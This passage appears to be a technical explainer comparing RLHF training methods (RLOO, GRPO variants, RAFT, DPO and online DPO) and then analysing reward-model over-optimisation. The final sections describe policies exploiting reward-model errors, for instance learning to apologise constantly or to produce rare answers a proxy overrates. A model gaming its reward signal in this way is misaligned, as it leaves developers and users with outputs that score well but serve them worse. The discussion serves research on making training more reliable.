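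*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a simpler fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by the group's standard deviation. Lambert shows that the resulting advantages equal RLOO's multiplied by the constant (G − 1)/G.

When rewards are pass-or-fail and groups are large, the RLOO update for a problem that the policy solves with probability p follows ∇p, while GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes its update follow ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO without the clip is equivalent to RLOO with that quantity as its reward, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The extra factor is 2 at p = 50% and about 10 at p = 1% or 99%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore recommends Dr. GRPO when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates.

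According to Lambert, one reason to keep dividing by the spread is that a group with one right answer among many wrong ones also has a small spread, and it may be the most useful group in the batch to learn from. This argument holds only if the answer scored as right is actually right. When a learned reward model gives all the answers nearly the same score, there is usually no rare success to learn from.

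### Ties and answer length

If all the answers to a prompt have the same reward, every RLOO and GRPO advantage is zero, so the compute used to generate them contributes nothing to the update. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards. For example, with eight answers per group, a policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets every answer right in 43% of groups. *RLOO Trainer*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used training library, lists the share of such groups among the metrics the trainer logs.

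DAPO, a set of modifications to GRPO, leaves these groups out. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) writes this rule as a constraint on the objective that requires each group to have at least one right answer and at least one wrong one. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the advantages in the remaining groups are biased, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the true advantage of a right answer is 0.99. But any group of eight that passes the filter has a success rate of at least one in eight, so the estimated advantage before scaling is at most 0.875. For a problem with a 99% success rate, the true advantage of a right answer is 0.01 and the estimate is at least 0.125.

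For RLOO, this bias is less serious than it sounds. The discarded groups would have contributed zero, so the average update for any one problem keeps its direction. If other groups replace them in the batch, the filter only increases the weight of very easy and very hard problems.

Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties because their scores can take almost any value. When a checker would give eight responses the same score, a reward model gives them slightly different scores, and GRPO rescales these small differences to the same spread as large ones. A filter for exact ties would miss these groups. Requiring a minimum spread might exclude them, but a developer would have to choose the threshold.

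GRPO's other well-known bias concerns length. The REINFORCE gradient adds up the contributions of an answer's tokens, but standard GRPO averages them. Suppose two bad answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so the update discourages the long answer's tokens only a tenth as much. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, this weaker penalty can make wrong answers progressively longer. Among good answers, averaging favours the short ones.

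Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed number, such as the maximum answer length, so every token with the same advantage has the same weight. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Many programs process a batch in several pieces and add up the gradients. Lambert warns that normalising each piece separately can reverse the balance between short and long answers. The reward model's preferences are therefore only one possible cause when answers grow longer during training.

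### Where the KL penalty goes

RLOO puts the KL penalty in the reward. It sums log(π/π_ref) over the tokens of an answer, multiplies the sum by β, and subtracts the result from the score before computing advantages. One token with a very large log-ratio therefore lowers the advantage of every token in the answer. PPO also subtracts the penalty from the reward, but does so token by token.

GRPO adds a separate penalty to the loss for each token:

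D = q − log q − 1, where q = π_ref/π

D is never negative, and its average over tokens sampled from the current policy is the KL divergence, so it is a good way to measure the divergence. But training follows the gradient of D, which is (1 − q) · ∇log π, whereas the gradient of the true KL divergence has log(1/q) in place of (1 − q). The table shows how much each version subtracts from the reward for a single token.

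| Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference model | Penalty in the reward | GRPO's penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 1.10β | 0.67β |
| 30% | 0.1% | 5.70β | 1.00β |
| 10% | 30% | −1.10β | −2.00β |

GRPO's deduction never exceeds β, however rare a token is under the reference model, while a deduction applied in the reward keeps growing as the token gets rarer. GRPO also gives a larger bonus than the reward version does to tokens that have become much less likely than they were under the reference model.

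*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) identifies the divergence that has this gradient, analysing whole answers rather than single tokens. Averaging (1 − π_ref/π) · ∇log π over the policy's answers gives −Σ π_ref · ∇log π, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the order of the models in the standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reversed penalty mainly discourages a policy from losing answers that the reference model would give, while the standard one mainly discourages it from giving answers that the reference model would not. The standard penalty is therefore the better safeguard against text that a reward model scores too highly. Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended the change. Multiplying the penalty by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that sampled the answers, restores the standard version.

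Many reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits it to encourage exploration. In *Lecture 3* of an online course, Lambert explains that the model has less to exploit when the reward comes from a checker, but calls the penalty critical when it comes from a learned model. Settings copied from a mathematics run may therefore be unsafe for training on preferences.

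### What GRPO optimises

Changing both the advantages and the penalty changes the policy that training aims for. Vojnovic and Yun worked out where GRPO would settle if it ran to the end, ignoring the clip. The standard objective leads to the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). For very large groups, GRPO leads to

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − (r(x, y) − r̄)/(βσ))

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the final policy itself. The strength of the penalty is now βσ instead of β, because GRPO divides the rewards by σ but leaves the penalty as it was. In the earlier example, σ is 1.87 for the first prompt and 0.0187 for the second. GRPO therefore holds the policy to the reference model a hundred times more loosely on the prompt where the scores hardly differ. The penalty also weakens as the policy settles on one answer, since σ shrinks.

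With groups of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between their scores. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO then maximises the chance of beating an answer from the previous version of the policy, which is a kind of win rate measured by the reward model.

Their formulas give the final probability of the better of two answers. The table uses β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer a probability of 50%.

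| Difference in score | Standard objective | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 71% | 85% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% | 85% |
| 5 | 99% | 71% | 85% |

At more typical values of β, GRPO's optimum gives the better answer nearly all the probability. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default in Hugging Face's library at the time. With that β and very large groups, the better answer gets at least 99.8% of the probability, even if its score is only 0.05 higher and the reference model gave it 1%. Under the standard objective with the same β, its probability would rise from 1% to about 3%.

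Real runs stop well short of these end points, and a network that shares its parameters across prompts can't optimize each prompt separately, but the formulas still show the direction in which training pushes the model. GRPO learns from the order and relative spacing of the scores within a group, and discards how much better the best answer is in absolute terms. Little is lost when the scores come from a checker, but with a reward model trained on preferences, the size of the gap is the only indication of how confident the reward model is. Vojnovic and Yun show that subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and using the usual KL penalty, essentially restores the original RLHF objective.

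### Several steps on one batch

In their basic form, REINFORCE and RLOO take one gradient step on each batch. Taking more steps requires a correction, because the updated policy is no longer the one that sampled the answers. GRPO uses PPO's correction, the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, along with PPO's clipping.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), usually shortened to GSPO, objects that the reward belongs to the whole answer, so the ratio should too. Token ratios are also erratic in long answers and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. GSPO therefore computes one ratio for the whole answer:

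s = (π(y|x)/π_old(y|x))^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. Without the exponent, a few tokens could swing the ratio wildly, and answers of different lengths would need different clipping limits. With it, the ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios and stays very close to 1. Suppose one token in a 2,000-token answer doubles in probability and the rest do not change. The ratio is 1.00035, just inside the usual upper limit of 1.0004. GRPO would stop updating that one token, whereas GSPO keeps or drops the answer as a whole.

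*HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as one unit. The reason GSPO works is also uncertain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with and without GSPO's ratio as a weight, keeping the clip in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This preliminary test suggests that the benefit comes from ignoring answers whose probability has moved too far, rather than from reweighting the others.

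CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation) addresses a different fault in PPO's clip. Rare tokens reach the upper limit after tiny absolute changes in probability, such as a rise from 1% to 1.2%, and Lambert notes that some of them begin key steps of reasoning. CISPO caps the ratio, treats it as a fixed weight and multiplies the ordinary REINFORCE gradient by it. A token past the upper limit therefore still contributes to the update, with a weight of 1.2. This introduces some bias and removes PPO's safeguard, which stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio passes the limit.

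With one step per batch and exact probabilities, every ratio is 1 and these differences disappear. But large training systems rarely have exact probabilities, because they usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences give the same model slightly different probabilities in each. Developers commonly correct for this with a second weight, capped at a value such as 2.

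The mismatch also undermines the proof that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient. The proof relies on ∇log π averaging to zero, which it does only if the samples come from exactly the distribution being trained. Otherwise, the average advantage adds a steady bias unrelated to which tokens did well. Lambert describes a recent remedy called score centring, which subtracts from ∇log π its average under the sampling program. Storing every token's probability at every position would take too much memory, so programmers keep only the probabilities of the most likely tokens and approximate the rest.

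### Updating on part of an answer

All these methods normally give every token in an answer the same advantage, so training has to process the whole answer. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, aim to reduce this computation. They had a 7-billion-parameter model finish partial solutions to mathematics problems, 32 times each. As the partial solutions got longer, the success rate often levelled off well before the end of the original answer, which suggests that the later tokens add little information about what went right or wrong.

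Prefix-Sampling PPO has no value model, despite its name. It generates and scores complete answers, then picks a random cutoff for each and updates only on the tokens before it. Ignoring the later tokens would bias the gradient on its own, so the method multiplies the contribution of each kept token t by 1/ξ_t, where ξ_t is the probability that the token falls before the cutoff. A token kept in a quarter of updates counts four times as much when it is kept, so the average update is the same as with the full answer, but individual updates are noisier.

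Hwang and Kim choose the cutoff probabilities to keep this noise low for a given average length. Tokens are more likely to be kept where their gradients are large and the final result is still uncertain. They estimate this uncertainty by comparing the next-token probabilities in successful and failed answers to the same prompt. If the two sets hardly overlap at some position, the result is already easy to predict there. Hwang and Kim report that the update uses much less computation and peak memory, with accuracy close to that of other methods without a value model. Generation still takes as much computation as before, because the reward depends on the finished text and the policy must therefore generate each answer to the end.

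## Training on the best samples or on ranked pairs of samples

Developers can use the reward model's scores to choose training examples instead of to weight updates. They sample several answers to a prompt from the policy and keep either the highest-scoring one or a pair in which one scores higher than the other. Training then works much like supervised fine-tuning and needs no value model.

### Imitating the best of n answers

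Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This improves the output without any training, but the policy must generate n answers for every request. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the highest-scoring answers moves that extra sampling into training.

*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeats three steps. The policy generates K answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model selects the top answer for each prompt, and the policy trains on these answers with the ordinary SFT loss. Since the steps run separately, only one model has to be in memory at a time.

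The researchers tested RAFT on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using conversations with an assistant. With K = 32 samples per prompt, RAFT raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.29, while PPO reached 2.08. Human judges preferred RAFT's answers on 66 of 100 prompts and PPO's on 14. Against a PPO run with half the KL penalty, they preferred RAFT's on 44 and PPO's on 32. The comparison gave RAFT an advantage, because memory limits forced the researchers to train only small added matrices with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model. Each additional sample helped less. In a separate set of runs, the reward was 2.18 with 8 samples, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32.

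Meta used the same idea, under the name rejection sampling, to train its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it was the only reinforcement learning method up to the fourth version, after which Meta ran PPO on top of it. The 70-billion-parameter model generated all the answers, and the smaller models learned from them. At first, each version trained only on samples from the one before, and some skills got worse. For example, the third version wrote worse rhyming poems than earlier ones. Adding the best answers from all previous rounds largely fixed this. For Llama 3, Meta typically drew 10 to 30 samples per prompt, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

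### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Researchers usually give the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, let u be the probability that a fresh sample scores lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which equals log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. For the best answer, E[log u] is −1/n.

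| n | KL divergence | Chance that the best of n outscores one fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a policy has just two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%, the best of 16 samples is almost always the better answer. The true divergence is about log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84. The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. For n = 16 and δ = 0.00001, that is less than 0.005. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers but can be far off for one-word replies.

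It also covers only one round. If a policy learned to imitate the best of 4 samples perfectly, the best of 4 new samples would be as good as the best of 16 original ones. Ten perfect rounds with n = 8 would match picking the best of about a billion original samples, with a divergence of about 20. Real networks imitate less well, but a small n doesn't keep a policy near its starting point if training runs for many rounds. Dong and colleagues' runs with K = 8 took 15 to 18 rounds to converge.

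### The cost of discarding the other samples

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RAFT with RLOO, which learns from every sample. On reward for unseen prompts, RLOO with two samples matched or beat RAFT with four. The win rates, with GPT-4 as judge, were mostly in line with this:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Conversations (Pythia) | Conversations (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
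| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |

They then added random noise to the reward model's scores, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. Both methods reached lower rewards, but RAFT's reward fell far more than the other method's at the two higher noise levels.

A small example shows why. Suppose two answers have true scores of 2 and 1, and each score gets noise with a standard deviation of 3. The worse answer then scores higher 41% of the time, and RAFT imitates it as strongly as it would the better one, so it favours the better answer only 59% to 41%. RLOO's advantages are also noisy, but the errors cancel out over many prompts, so the advantages still average +1 and −1, which reflects the full difference in true scores.

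Dong and colleagues had expected ranking to be more robust to noise than PPO. Ranking protects against changes in the scale of the scores, but not against errors that change their order. It also limits the effect of a single absurdly high score, which can only rank its sample first.

A strong KL penalty also hurt RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues subtracted the penalty from each score before ranking and raised its coefficient β to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. RAFT then achieved lower rewards than RLOO and moved further from the reference model, which the penalty should have prevented. They point out that a large penalty can change which answer ranks first.

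The form of the ideal policy suggests another reason. At the optimum, the score minus the KL penalty is the same for every answer to a prompt, so all RLOO advantages are zero and the updates stop. RAFT still imitates the top answer at full strength, however small its lead. This matters less with milder penalties. Dong and colleagues used β of up to 0.1, and the penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point while the reward fell only from 2.14 to 2.03.

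*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) connects RAFT to the cross-entropy method, a general optimisation technique from the 1990s that repeatedly draws a batch of candidates, keeps the top fraction and refits the sampling distribution to them. The paper's version stores recent attempts, draws small random batches from the store, and trains on the top K of every C attempts. RAFT is the special case that keeps one winner per prompt and then empties the store.

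The method suits agents working on live systems, where several attempts often can't be restarted from the same state. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, keeping the top one or two of five attempts did about as well as GRPO and PPO. On a question-answering task with a search tool, the method reached 35.5% accuracy, against 33.6% for GRPO and 32.5% for PPO in an earlier paper's runs.

Keeping three of five attempts made the Sokoban policy collapse after it reached a success rate of about 40%. When a batch had fewer than three successes, failed attempts filled the remaining places and the policy learned to imitate them. GRPO would have given those failures negative advantages. The rewards in these experiments came from task outcomes. Scores from a preference-trained reward model, by contrast, aren't comparable across prompts, so ranking answers to different prompts against each other could favour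 prompts with high scores rather than better answers.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains on pairs, so it also learns what to avoid. It starts from the ideal policy for the standard RLHF objective, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Only the difference between two rewards matters under the Bradley-Terry model, so the term with Z(x), which is the same for both answers, cancels. Replacing π* with the policy being trained turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the policy itself:

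L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and the margin m is the expression inside σ. Each gradient step pushes log π(y_w|x) up and log π(y_l|x) down with a weight of β · σ(−m), which shrinks as m grows. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 means that the ratio of the two answers' probabilities has grown by a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. In answers of 100 tokens, this takes an average change of only 0.1 per token in each answer's log-probability.

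The original DPO needs only a fixed set of human comparisons, but online DPO trains on fresh samples. At each step, the current policy writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a reward model or a judge (often another language model) ranks them. Online DPO then applies the original DPO loss to a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked answer.

With two fresh samples, online DPO and RLOO move the policy in the same direction. Both raise the log-probability of one answer and lower that of the other by equal amounts. RLOO's step is proportional to the difference in reward, including the KL penalty. Online DPO's step depends on how far the policy has already separated the pair, not on the size of the reward difference.

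REBEL, a method from 2024, keeps the size of the difference by treating the problem as regression. It minimises

( (1/η) · [log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x))] − [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] )²

where π_t is the policy before the update and η sets the step size. If two answers score almost the same, the target is close to zero and REBEL leaves their relative probability almost unchanged. DPO would keep pushing them apart.

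### Fresh samples or a better loss?

Online DPO uses the same loss as ordinary DPO but trains on fresh samples, so comparing the two shows how much fresh samples matter. It isn't obvious that they should help, because the reward model that ranks them was usually trained on the same human comparisons that ordinary DPO uses directly. In that case, the new rankings contain no new human judgments.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled the answer pairs in four public datasets. In the offline runs, the researchers trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. In the online runs, they used the same labels to train a preference model, which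 then ranked the policy's own samples. The only other difference was that they tried several settings offline and only one online.

The online runs reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, as judged by the gold model, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The gap was larger for summaries and helpful conversations than for the other two datasets. It narrowed only slowly as policy size increased to 3 and 11 billion parameters.

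The researchers then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but the shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on all but one dataset. Online training's advantage therefore did not come simply from more varied answers. It did not come from better answers either, since offline training on pairs generated entirely by the final online policy produced a policy only slightly better than the SFT model. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts. A little shuffling did no harm, so samples can be slightly out of date.

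When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with imitation of the better answer in each pair, offline training on the shuffled pairs matched online training. One plausible reason is that imitating a good answer helps at any time, whereas making a bad answer less likely helps only while the policy is likely to give it. The offline IPO runs also lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the dataset, though they lowered that of the rejected answers more. The loss still fell, but nothing in it determined which other answers became more likely.

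Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse this problem mathematically. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B about 50% each and answer C one in a million, and the dataset says only that A is better than B. These two policies have exactly the same DPO loss, because the ratio of A to B is the same:

| | A | B | C | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
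| Policy 1 | 60% | 40% | practically 0 | 0.02 |
| Policy 2 | 6% | 4% | 90% | 12 |

An online method would sample C from the second policy and apply a large KL penalty to it, but offline DPO never trains on C. Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO can fail this way even when it learns the rewards of the dataset's answers almost perfectly, unless the reference model covers every possible answer. Methods that sample from the policy need weaker coverage, because a penalty on fresh samples keeps the KL divergence below 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. This bound is loose. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.05, it is 200.

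They tested the idea with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the fixed human comparisons and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples, which need no scores. They trained both methods to summarise Reddit posts, with three random seeds each and GPT-4 as judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
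| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Fresh samples therefore help even when no one ranks them. The smaller model's standard deviations were about 2.5 points, so its gain in win rate is less certain than its drop in divergence. But better control of the divergence can't fully explain the advantage of online training, because HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had reached in earlier work, and Tang and colleagues found an online advantage even at equal divergence.

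In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two losses and varied how often the model generating the samples was updated. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. Every s training steps, they copied the trained weights to the program that generates answers. Training is fully online when s = 1. In the offline runs, the starting model generated all the answers. For conversations, DPO trained on the answers that a public reward model scored highest and lowest. For mathematics, it trained on a random right answer and a random wrong one, as marked by a checker.

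| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to judge answers to user requests. Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points on MATH-500, 30 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Online DPO and GRPO differed by 1, 8 and 4 points on the same benchmarks, and each method scored higher on one of the two conversation benchmarks. This version of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the scores or by answer length, and it took one step per batch, so it was close to RLOO.

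In mathematics, samples could be up to 100 steps old without a measurable loss. In conversations, the researchers tested only s = 5 and s = 10, because 32 steps covered all 1,000 training prompts and s = 100 was too unstable with the settings used. Less frequent copying lets developers generate many answers in parallel while training continues. The reference model also needed updating in the mathematics runs. When it stayed frozen, as in InstructGPT, online DPO's answers sometimes became very short and accuracy fell.

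Using more of the samples made little difference to DPO. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues paired every right answer with every wrong one, and then added the GRPO loss, but neither change noticeably improved the results. RAFT's weakness against RLOO may therefore come less from discarding samples than from having no bad answers to make less likely. This is a guess, because the experiments did not include RAFT and all started from the same model.

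## Why a fixed reward model fails as the policy changes

The policy trains on fresh samples, but the reward model that scores them usually stays fixed. The reward model learned from comparisons of answers that came mostly from SFT models, and the policy moves away from those models during training. Eventually the scores tend to keep rising while answer quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. It affects RLOO, GRPO and online DPO as well as PPO, because the error is in the scores, which all these methods use.

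### How training finds the errors

A reward model can have high measured accuracy and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose the SFT model gives one kind of bad answer 0.01% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 5 while correctly scoring everything else at about 0. Only 1 in 5,000 random pairs of answers includes the bad one, so the error hardly affects measured accuracy. But the optimal policy for the standard objective multiplies each answer's SFT probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. It gives the bad answer 1.5% of the time at β = 1, 69% of the time at β = 0.5, and practically always at β = 0.2.

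Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a policy optimised against a reward model can fall far short of the best policy, even when the reward model has a small error on its training data. Test error is an average over typical answers, whereas optimisation pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, however rare they are. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. If an SFT model seldom apologises, such a flaw barely lowers the reward model's accuracy on its answers, but a policy trained on the scores can learn to apologise all the time.

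Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that preference comparisons determine little about how a reward model scores unusual answers. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. At 3 billion parameters, the models' average accuracy on pairs of summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Each model also scored its own choices higher than the others did. As RLHF went on, the models agreed less about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

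### Why more of the old data may not help

More comparisons reduce errors from a small sample. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that another kind of error remains even with unlimited comparisons of SFT answers.

Let θ° be the reward model parameters that best predict human choices between SFT answers, and θ* the parameters that best predict choices between the current policy's answers. Unlimited old data leads to θ°. But by definition, no parameters have a lower loss on the current policy's answers than θ*, so

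L_current(θ°) ≥ L_current(θ*)

The two sides are equal at the first training step, when the policy is still the SFT model. After that, θ° is generally worse. Because the policy gradient depends on the reward model's scores, the gradient estimate converges to the wrong value as more old data is added.

Suppose an answer with k examples has a true quality of 4k − k², which peaks at two examples, and the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per example. If SFT answers contain zero to two examples, the best fit adds a positive amount for each one. Training then pushes the policy towards three, four and five examples, although an answer with five is worse than one with none. More comparisons of SFT answers would not correct this, because the best fit to those answers would still be positive. On answers with two to four examples, the best fit would subtract for each one.

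The argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for both sets of answers. In the example, a reward model that could fit a curve would learn 4k − k² from the SFT answers and correctly predict the decline. The argument also assumes that the SFT model gives every possible answer some probability, so that unlimited data would cover them all. Language models do this in principle, but real data are limited, and a flexible reward model may never be trained on the kinds of answer that the policy ends up giving.

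The inequality doesn't show how large the loss is, and it could be small for a large reward model. It also measures the loss against θ*, which is only the best available approximation to human preferences. Ackermann and colleagues therefore prove that the standard procedure can aim at the wrong policy, but only experiments can show whether people or gold models rate the result lower. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model with extra weight on old comparisons whose answers the new policy is more likely to give.

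### Gao and colleagues' curves

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of over-optimisation. They optimised against proxy reward models with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold model's score. Most of their PPO runs had no KL penalty. The table gives their formulas for the gain in gold score over the SFT policy, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

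| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The best-of-n score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), which one chart caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score. Best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The constants differ between the two methods, so the formulas alone don't show which is safer.

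The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has less support, because they settled on it after trying several others and it can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models did better. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak in this formula. If α/β is 3, cutting β by a tenth moves the peak 40% further out and raises it by 26%. For best-of-n, the same cut would move the peak out by only 11% and raise it by the same percentage.

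More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons barely reduced the loss, whereas 8,000 different comparisons clearly reduced it. Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, although the larger one had less to gain.

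Best-of-n improved and over-optimised at lower KL divergence than PPO. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised, since policy changes unrelated to reward also add to it. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

Random noise in the scores can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average, so the proxy overstates the improvement, but the expected gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. This explanation fits the distribution-shift argument,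 but they did not test it directly, and noise with a different distribution could also cause a decline.

One of the paper's sample prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 was about potholes and had the highest scores of the three from both models, 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the correct one because it is also a reward model, and these curves measure agreement with it.

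### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows with √(min{K, log M}), where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, answers have independent, normally distributed qualities. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so a policy can do no better than pick the top answer among those compared. The expected maximum of m normal variables grows roughly as √(2 log m), which explains the log M term.

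This growth is slow, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, because a larger budget brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per test prompt. For a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to favor either. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Both fitted far better than √M, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. PPO needs more divergence for the same gain, so a developer could not simply use log M as the limit in a PPO run.

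### Over-optimisation without PPO

The distribution-shift argument does not depend on how the policy is updated. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which doesn't update the policy at all. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimisation, so their results are not evidence that RLOO avoids it. Razin, Wang and colleagues later used RLOO in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) and found that when training on a proxy reward went on long enough, the true reward levelled off early and sometimes fell.

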